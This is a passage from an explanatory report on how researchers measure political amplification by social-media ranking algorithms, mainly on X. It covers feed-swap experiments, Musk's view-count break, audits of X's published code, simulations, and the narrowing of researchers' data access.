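| All these political views combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 |

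Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no statistically significant effects. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, so the effect could be very small or fairly large. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or affective polarisation. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions about current issues change more easily than political identities.

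A significant result in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. But the switched-off group was about three times as large as the switched-on group, and its estimate is more precise. Its published P value for the combined political views implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD. If switching the ranked feed off had undone the 0.12 SD shift that switching it on produced, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

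Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds, an amplification of 72%, and from 52.4% to 54.2%, or 3%, in those of Republicans and independents. Yet the change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. An amplification ratio therefore does not predict whose opinions a feed will influence. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are too small for a firm conclusion about the difference in opinion change between them.

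Participants knew which feed they were using, but not what the researchers expected to find. About 18% of those who completed the first survey never completed the last one. Dropout was almost equal in the two assigned groups, but people asked to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. Gauthier and colleagues tested whether dropout could explain the results and concluded that it did not. Like Facebook in 2020, X could have changed its ranking during the experiment without telling anyone.

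### Why switching off may not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, and that they keep following those accounts after they leave the feed. Their evidence comes from participants who shared their X usernames. Among those who started on the chronological feed, people assigned to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They also followed more conservative activists, but there was no detectable effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the ranked feed off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

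These follows carried over into the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the researchers looked at what each participant's chronological feed would show. The share of posts by conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had not, a relative increase of 60%.

This matters for every measurement that uses an experienced user's chronological feed as the baseline, because past ranking has already partly shaped that feed. For example, conservative accounts might write 15% of the posts in Lena's chronological feed before she first tries the ranked feed. Seven weeks later, after she has followed some of the accounts it showed her, their share might be 24%. If her ranked feed then amplifies such posts by 20%, they make up 28.8% of it.

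| Baseline | Conservative posts in baseline | Conservative posts in ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's chronological feed today | 24% | 28.8% | 28.8 ÷ 24 − 1 = +20% |
| The chronological feed she would have had without ranking | 15% | 28.8% | 28.8 ÷ 15 − 1 = +92% |

Ranking has added 13.8 percentage points in total, but comparing her two feeds today shows only 4.8 of them. The other nine came through the accounts she followed. The two effects multiply (1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92), so the total amplification is 92%. At the ends of the confidence interval for the nine-point increase, it would be 41% or 144%, so the size of the effect through followed accounts is very uncertain. That effect can also be negative if people unfollow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them too often.

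Recordings of volunteers' two feeds measure only the 20%. Twitter's holdout group came closer to the full figure because Twitter assigned many of the accounts to that group when they joined, before a ranked timeline could influence whom they followed. The people who started on X's chronological feed in 2023 may have used the ranked feed in earlier years, since it was the default. If so, even the experiment that switched them to the ranked feed misses some of that feed's influence.

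The effects may have lasted because people kept following accounts they had discovered. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately, because it did not randomly assign people to keep or drop those accounts. The explanation is also incomplete, because switching the ranked feed off did change what people saw. They saw more posts by liberal news outlets (up 0.50 SD) and conservative ones (up 0.28 SD), but their opinions did not detectably change. Facebook's chronological feed had likewise greatly changed what people saw without changing their attitudes.

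The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people who started on each feed, because the researchers randomised the feed that participants moved to, not the one they started with. Whatever led some people to choose the chronological feed before the experiment might also make them react more strongly to ranking. Adjusting for age, education, race and similar characteristics left the results much the same, but a difference in personality could still explain the asymmetry.

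Studies in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support for the proposed explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

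### Changing one kind of content

An experiment that swaps one feed for another changes the politics, news, anger and entertainment people see all at once, so it cannot show which of them affected people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's exposure to only one kind of post. A revised version appeared in *Science* in 2025.

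Participants installed a browser extension that sent their ranked X feed to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these counted as antidemocratic or hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

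The study took place in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged. During the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. A second experiment inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which increased exposure by 23%. The extension took these posts from other participants' feeds because the researchers could not access all of X's posts.

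The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more of both when they saw more hostile posts, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

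Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they are unlikely to have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. How the effect depends on the amount of exposure is less clear, because a 23% increase changed feelings about as much as a 91% reduction. The wide confidence intervals may explain this, or the inserted posts may have had more influence because they matched the reader's own side.

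Piccardi and colleagues compared each altered feed with X's ordinary ranked feed, so they measured how hostile posts affect readers, not how much X amplifies those posts. They suggest that X probably does amplify them, since political posts get more engagement than others. But in their data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so supporting their suggestion would require separate evidence about what the ranking promotes.

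*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for six months around the 2024 election. It assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which ran across Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

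Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. The effect on polarisation is small, but the experiment changed feeds only in desktop browsers, and participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones.

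### Where the experiments still disagree

The experiments that swapped whole feeds found no change in affective polarisation, and neither did the Facebook experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. Only the experiments that reordered or added posts based on their content found a change. These results may be compatible. Judging by its published P value, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for partisanship and affective polarisation combined has a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD, so their experiment could have missed a change as small as the one Stray and colleagues detected.

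The effects of different changes to a feed may also cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed contained far less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. If the first change made people a degree warmer towards the other party and the second made them a degree colder, an experiment that swapped the feeds would find no effect. Experiments like that of Piccardi and colleagues could test each change separately.

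The larger disagreement is over whether the Meta results mean that feed ranking has little influence on political attitudes, or that three months on a chronological feed could not undo influence that had already occurred. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the X and Meta findings complementary. He adds that ranking for engagement could favour other political views in other countries.

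The platforms also differ, so the X experiment cannot show which explanation is right for Facebook. Meta could test this by assigning new users to a chronological or a ranked feed when they join, then surveying both groups after a year or more. If their attitudes differed, the null result from 2020 would probably reflect earlier exposure. If they did not, the explanation based on followed accounts would be much less plausible for Facebook.

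Even that experiment would miss any effect of ranking on what people post, because both groups see posts by the same authors. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this as a limit of the Meta study, and it also applies to the other studies. To measure that effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or a largely separate community, so that authors there had a reason to write differently.

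## Inferring amplification from public counts and published code

Feed recordings and experiments have to be running when the ranking changes, so they rarely help with a suspected change in the past. Outsiders can instead look for sudden breaks in the view and engagement counts that X displays under posts, or read the ranking code that X has published. Neither shows what was in anyone's feed, so researchers need assumptions to draw conclusions about exposure.

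### A break in Elon Musk's view counts

Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, the day a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic, researchers at two Australian universities, compared the public counts on Musk's posts before and after that date with those of other prominent accounts. According to Graham, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%.

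The researchers took the date of the break from the data. Iyer (2024) explains in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that they used a method called CUSUM, which subtracts the overall average from each figure and keeps a running total of the differences. If Musk's posts averaged 4, 4, 4, 10, 10 and 10 million views on six successive days, the overall average would be 7 million and the running total, in millions, would be −3, −6, −9, −6, −3, 0. The total stops falling and starts rising after the third day, so the break is dated there.

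The researchers then used a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change in the comparison accounts from the change in Musk's. Before the break, his posts averaged about 4.4 million more views than the others'. As an illustration, if Musk's average rose from 4.6 million to 11.1 million and the others' rose from 0.2 million to 0.3 million, the result would be (11.1 − 4.6) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 6.4 million additional views, which is close to the researchers' estimate.

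They also compared five prominent accounts from each party, using 56,184 posts from 1 January to 25 October 2024. In this comparison, the break came on 14 July. The Republican accounts already had more views than the Democratic ones, and they gained an additional 952,300 after the endorsement, but reposts showed no significant difference between the parties. Iyer reports that the researchers did not find evidence of party bias as compelling as their evidence about Musk. They could not be sure they had every post, because X had restricted researchers' access to its data.

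### What comparison accounts can rule out

Comparison accounts can rule out causes that affect everyone in the same way, such as more people opening X that week or a new method of counting views, but not causes specific to Musk. His endorsement of Trump was itself news, and over the next three months he gave more than $100 million to a group promoting Trump, so people had reasons to look for his posts in particular.

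Subtracting raw views can also create a gap even when no account has gained an advantage. If every account's views rise by 50%, an account that averages 4.6 million gains 2.3 million, while one that averages 0.2 million gains 0.1 million. This doesn't explain Musk's result, because his percentage increases were also much larger than the others'. It could explain the party gap, since the Republican accounts started with more views.

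A better test is whether people who saw the posts became more likely to react. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, applied it to an earlier episode. In February 2023, Musk announced changes to Twitter's algorithm, and users began complaining that his tweets were filling their feeds. From 13 to 16 February, his views rose to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month, while Joe Biden's showed no such rise. Musk's likes also rose, but his likes per view showed no systematic change. If his tweets had become more interesting, a larger share of viewers should have liked them, so Gravino and colleagues concluded that the tweets' appeal did not explain the additional views.

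In July 2024, by contrast, reposts per view rose by about 42% (3.38 ÷ 2.38) and likes per view by about 20% (2.86 ÷ 2.38), if the three percentages describe averages for the same posts. These increases fit a jump in public interest better than a boost that showed Musk's posts to indifferent users. They do not rule out a boost aimed at Trump supporters, who would have liked and reposted more.

The two explanations can both be true. X's software predicts engagement, so when people start reacting more to Musk, it will show his posts to more users even if nobody changes the code. His posts would then gain exposure relative to a chronological feed, but without any special treatment. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Graham and Andrejevic allow for this uncertainty by writing that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift".

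Data from outside X can show whether interest rose elsewhere, but not always which rise came first. In February 2023, Google searches for Musk and posts about him on other platforms peaked at the same time as his views on Twitter. Gravino and colleagues treat the peak in outside interest as a possible effect of the boost. Without Musk's announcements and the press reports, someone could have read that peak as the cause of the rise in his Twitter views.

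In the party comparison, the break affected accounts on both sides. According to the abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, this suggests changes to the platform. But the attempt to kill a presidential candidate on 13 July would also raise view counts for political accounts in both parties. Recordings of the same users' feeds from before and after that date could distinguish between the two explanations, as could X's record of changes to its ranking.

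### What X published and what it left out

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023 and updated it that July. X made one more substantial update to the repository, in September 2025, and published a rewritten system separately in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version, which has roughly 615,000 lines of code.

Researchers found 13 places in X's published code where a part that runs depends on something X did not publish. The most important missing piece is the trained model that predicts engagement. X published neither its parameters nor its training data. The code also sets all 30 ranking weights to zero by default. Every post would score zero with those defaults, so the real values must come from settings outside the published code.

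X's 2023 code release included some weights in a documentation file, and X published weights for its newer system in August 2026. The order of a feed also depends on the predictions that these weights multiply.

Code is still good evidence that a mechanism exists. The 2023 code multiplied a post's score if its author had a paid blue checkmark, by 4 for users who followed the author and by 2 for users who did not. No audit of feeds could have identified this deliberate advantage with such certainty. But multiplying a post's score by 4 does not multiply its exposure by 4. A post already at the top of the feed gains nothing, while one in 500th place may become visible for the first time. To turn the multiplier into an amplification ratio, a researcher would need the scores of the competing posts.

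By 2025, these boosts had disappeared or remained only in code that no longer ran. The prediction model still took the checkmark as an input and might raise or lower a post's score because of it. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in abandoned 2023 code. An auditor who did not check which parts still ran could have reported those settings as current features.

In the 2025 code, X's language model Grok also labels each post's political inclination. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Consistent with this, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score or model input in the release that uses the label. However, the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives. This logging is off by default, but if X has turned it on, the company holds much of the exposure data that outside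 researchers lack.

### Checking that the published code is in use

Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the original repository has had only two substantial updates since its release. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X keep the published code in sync with the running system, and also publish the live settings and a list of which parts are active.

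Researchers can test some of the code's predictions from outside the platform. For example, the 2025 code removes every post older than 48 hours before it scores the rest. If recorded feeds regularly included older posts among the ranked ones, the running system would differ from the published code. If they included none, that would support the 48-hour rule but would be only weak evidence for the rest of the code, because many other systems could have the same rule.

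A stronger test would require X's cooperation. The auditor would have to choose a random sample of real feed requests, so that X could not supply only those that matched the published code. For each request, X would provide the candidate posts, the model's predictions, the settings and the final order. The auditor would run the published code on the same inputs and compare the resulting order with X's. If the code reproduced the order of 990 out of 1,000 feeds, it would probably be close to the running version.

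### A simulation of why misinformation spreads

Researchers can fill the gaps in the published code with their own models and simulate the result. Li and Gao (2026) did this in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* to test whether X's method of adding up predicted reactions favours unreliable sources.

They divide reactions into fast ones (likes and reposts), which take one click, and slow ones (replies and quote posts), which require writing something. Because X adds the predictions together, enough of one kind can make up for a lack of the other. With the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, consider two posts:

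| | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.825 |
| Post B | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.885 |

Post B ranks first although users are five times as likely to reply to A. Li and Gao propose a "gate" that reduces the score of posts with few predicted slow reactions:

gated score = score ÷ (1 + e^(−(R − θ) ÷ s))

R is the part of the score that comes from slow reactions, θ is the threshold, and s sets how gradually the gate opens. With θ = 0.4 and s = 0.67, A scores about 0.50 and B about 0.36, so A moves ahead of B.

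Li and Gao studied 40.3 million election-related posts on X from between May and November 2024. They classed a post as low- or high-credibility by the websites it linked to, and could label about 2.2% of posts this way. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies averaged 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts and 46% for high-credibility ones. They trained their own model to predict four reactions, then simulated how much exposure 2,500 posts of each type would get under different scoring rules.

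The gate cut the low-credibility share of exposure by 5% with a threshold of 1 and by about 8% with a threshold of 2. Changing the weights worked less well. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74% increased low-credibility posts' exposure relative to high-credibility ones, and none achieved 80% of the gate's effect. Li and Gao conclude that adding the predictions together gives unreliable sources an advantage, whatever the weights.

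That advantage exists only relative to the gate. In X's real view counts, low-credibility posts averaged about a third as many views as high-credibility ones, and the simulation of the ordinary score gave a similar ratio of 37%. The narrowing of the gap that the paper describes therefore seems to mean that low-credibility posts, which already get fewer views, fall further behind. The simulation had no chronological feed for comparison, so it does not show that X's ranking amplifies misinformation relative to one.

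It also cannot explain why misinformation travels faster, because the simulator spreads every post's exposure over 24 hours on a schedule that depends only on when the author posted it, and reposts bring no new viewers. Each post gets one score for the whole platform, whereas X calculates a separate score for each user. Li and Gao also had to invent a weight for quote posts, because the 2023 release did not include one. Their model used 18 features of each post, while X's used several thousand. Still, the simulated exposure matched real view counts fairly well, with low-credibility posts receiving 22.1% of simulated exposure and 20.6% of real views.

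The most doubtful assumption is that replies are thoughtful. X's former head of product acknowledged that rewarding replies had promoted posts designed to provoke anger, and a gate that requires predicted replies could favour the same posts. In their own checks, Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate pushed misleading posts down slightly less than the rest. Posts that X's users had flagged with corrective notes also relied less on fast reactions than similar posts. The gate therefore works against some unreliable websites' pattern of engagement, not against false claims.

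### Reconstructing how X represents its users

X's recommender represents each account as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists to decide which accounts to suggest. To compare two accounts, it multiplies the numbers at each position and adds the results. If a user's list is (2, 1), an account with (3, 0) scores 6 and one with (0, 3) scores 3, so the first is the better suggestion. The real lists have 256 numbers, and X has not published them.

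In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) tried to reconstruct how X chooses its "Who to follow" suggestions. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France donated more than 2.5 million of these suggestions through a browser extension. Using X's published descriptions of its method, the researchers searched for lists of numbers that would reproduce the suggestions and the follow links among 26,509 accounts. Given one account that X had suggested and one friend of a friend that it had not, their model scored the suggested account higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reconstruction therefore captures part of X's behaviour but is far from exact.

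The researchers then looked for the weighted sum of the 256 numbers that best matched accounts' positions on a left–right scale. Across the 8,249 accounts with available positions, the correlation was 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match. Combining that many numbers would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 by chance in a sample of that size. The same method gave correlations of 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender.

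The high correlation may also partly reflect agreement between two summaries of the same network, because the left–right scale came from which members of parliament people followed and the reconstruction also used follow links. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that if follows and suggestions are enough to reveal people's politics, X's system can learn it too, since it has more data. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish exactly what X's embedding contains.

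Recommenders that learn from users' behaviour ordinarily learn their politics too, even if nobody designed them to. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a basic recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared, and it learned to represent the users' left–right positions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti are mainly concerned with privacy, because EU law restricts the processing of data that reveal political opinions.

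A system can use politics in every recommendation without amplifying either side. Suppose a platform has 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users and suggests ten accounts to each. If it ignores politics, everyone gets five accounts from each side, and left-leaning accounts receive 500 displays in total. If it uses politics, everyone gets eight accounts from their own side and two from the other. Left-leaning accounts still receive 50 × 8 + 50 × 2 = 500 displays, as do right-leaning ones. Amplification is 0% for both sides, although each user sees two accounts from the other side instead of five.

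Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found this kind of sorting in their reconstruction. When they removed the left–right information, the suggested accounts became more politically varied but covered much the same topics. They did not test whether either side gained exposure overall, and they studied account suggestions, not the ranking of posts.

A system with no representation of politics can still amplify one side, for example by promoting video if that side posts more of it. The evidence that X favours conservative posts comes from recorded feeds, such as those Gauthier and colleagues collected, so it does not depend on what the embedding contains.

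## The data platforms offer researchers

Some large platforms let approved researchers search public posts through an API, an interface that programs can query. These APIs supply posts and engagement counts, but most measurements of amplification also need a record of which users saw which posts.

| Measurement | Data it needs | What research interfaces supply |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a holdout group with users of the ranked feed | Exposure logs, experiment assignments, post content | Post content |
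| Testing a feed's effect on opinions | Experiment assignments, exposure logs, survey answers | None of these |
| Comparing a volunteer's ranked and chronological feeds | A record of both feeds, post content | Post content |
| Comparing a volunteer's feed with everything followed accounts published | A record of the feed, follow list, post content | Post content, plus follow lists on TikTok |
| Simulating a chronological feed | Follow lists, post content and times | Post content and times, plus follow lists on TikTok |
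| Sock-puppet audit | A record of each account's feed, post content, engagement counts | Post content and engagement counts |
| Finding a sudden break in public counts | Engagement and view counts over time | Counts, sometimes several days old |

View counts give only a total for each post, so they can't replace exposure logs. Adding these totals together can also count the same view twice. In a December 2024 version of its documentation, Meta explained that a view of a reshared post counts for both the original and the reshare. If people view a post 1,000 times directly and 400 times through a friend's reshare, the original's count is 1,400 and the reshare's is 400. These add up to 1,800, although there were only 1,400 views.

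### How access narrowed

Twitter used to be unusually open to researchers. WIRED's *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* reported in March 2023 that more than 17,500 academic papers since 2020 had used Twitter data. Approved academics could retrieve 10 million tweets a month for free and search the full archive, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later. Musk said he wanted to limit abuse by scammers and people manipulating opinion (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*).

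The new basic plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old academic allowance, and enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. These prices made some of the studies described earlier very expensive to repeat. If the accounts a volunteer follows publish 2,000 tweets in two weeks, the basic plan covers five volunteers a month, while the French audit that used this kind of baseline had 463 volunteers.

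Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) explains that researchers, watchdog organisations and journalists had used it to monitor posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements and its own privacy and security standards.

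A Meta spokesperson also argued that using CrowdTangle for misinformation research may have caused confusion because the tool was not designed to measure reach, according to Nieman Lab. The objection is reasonable, but CrowdTangle's replacement serves fewer people. heise online's *Final end* notes that applicants must be non-profit, which excludes most media companies, so many journalists lost access less than three months before the US presidential election.

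### What Meta and TikTok offer now

As of April 2026, Meta's Content Library covers public posts from Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels, with view counts for many of them. According to Meta, it includes personal Instagram accounts and Facebook profiles if they are verified or have at least 100 followers. Applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit organisation that does research as a core activity. A French secure-data centre, CASD, reviews applications. Researchers can publish their findings without Meta's approval.

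TikTok offers data on videos and public accounts, including whom an account follows and which videos it has liked or reposted. On its *Research Tools* page, TikTok invites applications from universities in the United States, the European Economic Area, Britain, Canada and Switzerland, and from non-profit research organisations in the EU. Brazilian institutions can apply only to study young people's safety online. Approved researchers can retrieve up to 100,000 records a day, or 2 million from follower and following lists, according to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

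Non-profit organisations outside academia have to use TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment, where the limit during testing is 5,000 records a day. *When Research APIs Close the Door*, by the independent Slovak research institute KInIT, reports that TikTok rejected the institute's first application because the platform counted only universities as academic. KInIT got working access in September 2025, after waiting 21 months.

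### Testing the interfaces against real feeds

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, first released in January 2026, compared what two platforms displayed with what their research interfaces returned. They ran one sock puppet on TikTok's For You feed and one on Instagram's Explore feed, both with the profile of an adult man in Switzerland. The TikTok account followed German political accounts before the federal election of February 2025. The Instagram account followed American ones before the US election of November 2024. (Parts of the paper swap the two periods, but the instructions for the sock puppets fit this version.)

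A language model classified each post as relevant to the election or not, and the software clicked "like" on the relevant ones. The software also saved everything the platform sent to the browser, including what never appeared on screen. The two accounts collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours. The comparison included every post, although political posts made up only about 10% of the TikTok feed and 41% of the Instagram feed.

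Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same posts in the research interfaces. On TikTok they could search by video ID. Meta's tool doesn't accept Instagram post numbers or links, so they first found each author's account and then searched for the caption. They manually checked the 79 posts without captions and 35 that shared a caption with a different author's post.

The interfaces returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure matches the effect of an old rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the collected posts each version of Meta's rule would exclude:

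| Minimum number of followers | Date introduced | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the study | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

Account size is therefore now a minor cause of missing posts, and the 50% figure does not describe the current Content Library. But Meta still lets researchers download Instagram posts only from accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. Researchers can now analyse many of the posts from smaller accounts inside Meta's system, but they can't export them.

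Deletion was probably the main reason a quarter of the TikTok videos were missing. When the researchers rechecked the collected videos on 17 February 2025, 17.7% were no longer public, and by 4 March 23.3% were not. Users had deleted some or made them private, and TikTok may have removed others. These losses could account for nearly all of the missing quarter, although the study could not separate the causes. Depending on the date of the check, 32.5% to 42.0% of the lost videos had over 100,000 plays, and 7.0% to 9.6% had over a million.

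Collecting posts quickly only partly solves the problem of posts disappearing from researchers' data. New TikTok videos can take 48 hours to enter the research interface, so a video that disappears within a day may never appear there. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete videos that are no longer available. Meta sends researchers lists of posts to delete.

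The interfaces also left out much of the metadata, the information attached to a post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields, while Meta's programming interface provided 100 and its web tool 14. An earlier comparison by other researchers, in July 2023, found 32 fields in TikTok's research interface, 83% fewer than the 186 on its website. Many of the missing fields may be irrelevant to research, but some Instagram fields have names that suggest they record reduced distribution, warnings before sharing or the outcome of a safety review. That information would help explain why a post gained or lost exposure. Meta does not document these fields, so researchers can only guess what they mean.

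Bekavac and Mayer identify creators and content that researchers see too little of. Meta's old rules reduced coverage of small accounts the most. New accounts can be missing from the Content Library for up to four days. TikTok excludes creators under 18, who made only 0.64% of the collected videos but would matter much more in a study of teenagers. Instagram Stories and livestreams were missing altogether.

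Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, adds that coverage favours English-speaking men. The January study did not find this. Bai and Gu (2026) report a closer result in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*. They compared TikTok's research interface with manual collection for 14 British and American comedians. The interface supplied transcripts for only about 10% of the videos, and more often for American men. This is weak evidence about TikTok as a whole, because the sample was small and every creator came from an English-speaking country.

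The size of the gaps in the January study is also uncertain, because the study used one account per platform and both accounts had political interests. The follower rules and deletion requirements, however, apply to every researcher who uses the tools.

### How missing posts distort an amplification ratio

Suppose people publish 1,000 public posts on a platform in one day, and 100 of those posts support a new party. A sock puppet's ranked feed shows 100 posts, 20 of which support the party. A random draw from all the day's posts would be expected to contain 10% party posts, so the feed's 20% share amounts to an amplification of 100%.

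Now suppose half of the party's posts come from accounts too small for the research interface, while everyone else's posts are available. The estimate depends on how the researcher uses the interface:

| Data | Party's share of feed | Party's share of baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | +100% |
| Complete feed, baseline from the interface | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 50 ÷ 950 = 5.3% | +280% |
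| Both from the interface; small accounts supply 10 of the 20 posts in the feed | 10 ÷ 90 = 11.1% | 5.3% | +111% |
| Both from the interface; small accounts supply 15 of the 20 posts in the feed | 5 ÷ 85 = 5.9% | 5.3% | +12% |

Comparing a complete recording of a feed with a baseline that lacks posts from small accounts greatly exaggerates a party's amplification. Removing those accounts' posts from the recording too mostly fixes the error if small accounts write the same share of the party's posts in the feed as on the platform. But if the ranking mainly promotes the party's small accounts, this correction hides nearly all the amplification.

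Deletions can hide amplification too. Suppose 100 misleading posts average 10,000 views, while ordinary posts, the baseline, average 5,000. Amplification is 100%. The platform then removes the 20 most-viewed misleading posts, which had 600,000 of the million views. The remaining 80 average 5,000 views, so a researcher who collects the data after the removal finds amplification of 0%.

Errors in the counts affect tests that use engagement per view. TikTok says its view counts can take up to ten days to update, and Bai and Gu found that its interface tended to return fewer views but more comments and shares than manual collection. If a video has 1,000 views and 50 comments but the interface returns 900 and 55, the calculated rate of comments per view is 6.1% instead of 5%. A researcher could mistake that difference for unusually strong interest in the video.

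### Collecting data without permission

Researchers can avoid these gaps by scraping, which means using software to copy data from web pages. Platforms' terms of service generally forbid scraping, and a platform can close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Scraping personal data can also break privacy law.

Facebook, now Meta, acted against two projects in 2021. One was New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising with a browser extension that let volunteers share the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook warned the researchers in October 2020 that they were breaking its terms and blocked their access in August 2021, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021). Clark (2021) gave the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote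 that the project had scraped data without authorisation, and that Facebook had acted in line with a privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest the order required Facebook's action, and Facebook had by then acknowledged that it did not. He added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, according to Engadget's *FTC rebukes Facebook for ‘misleading’ comments about NYU researchers*. Laura Edelson, who led the NYU project, doubted that privacy was the real reason. She and Julia Angwin discussed in an interview why Facebook had acted against the researchers personally but not against the extension.

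Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* accepts that NYU's browser extension increased Facebook's privacy risk. Every other outside use of Facebook's data, including constant commercial scraping, also increased that risk. The article concludes that the company also considered how research might affect its reputation and finances.

The second project, by the German group AlgorithmWatch, studied how Instagram ranked posts. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their feeds. In May 2021, Facebook told the group that the add-on broke its ban on automated data collection. It also said the project violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the feeds contained pictures of people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were sharing only what Instagram had shown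 them, and that its own server deleted other people's data on arrival.

Facebook had said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue. Because of the possible cost of a lawsuit, it ended the project on 13 July, and it deleted its data. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue. No court decided whether the project was lawful.

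US researchers had also worried that breaking a website's terms could count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The digital-rights group EFF argued in 2021 that a recent Supreme Court decision had weakened that reading of the law. Platforms could still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts.

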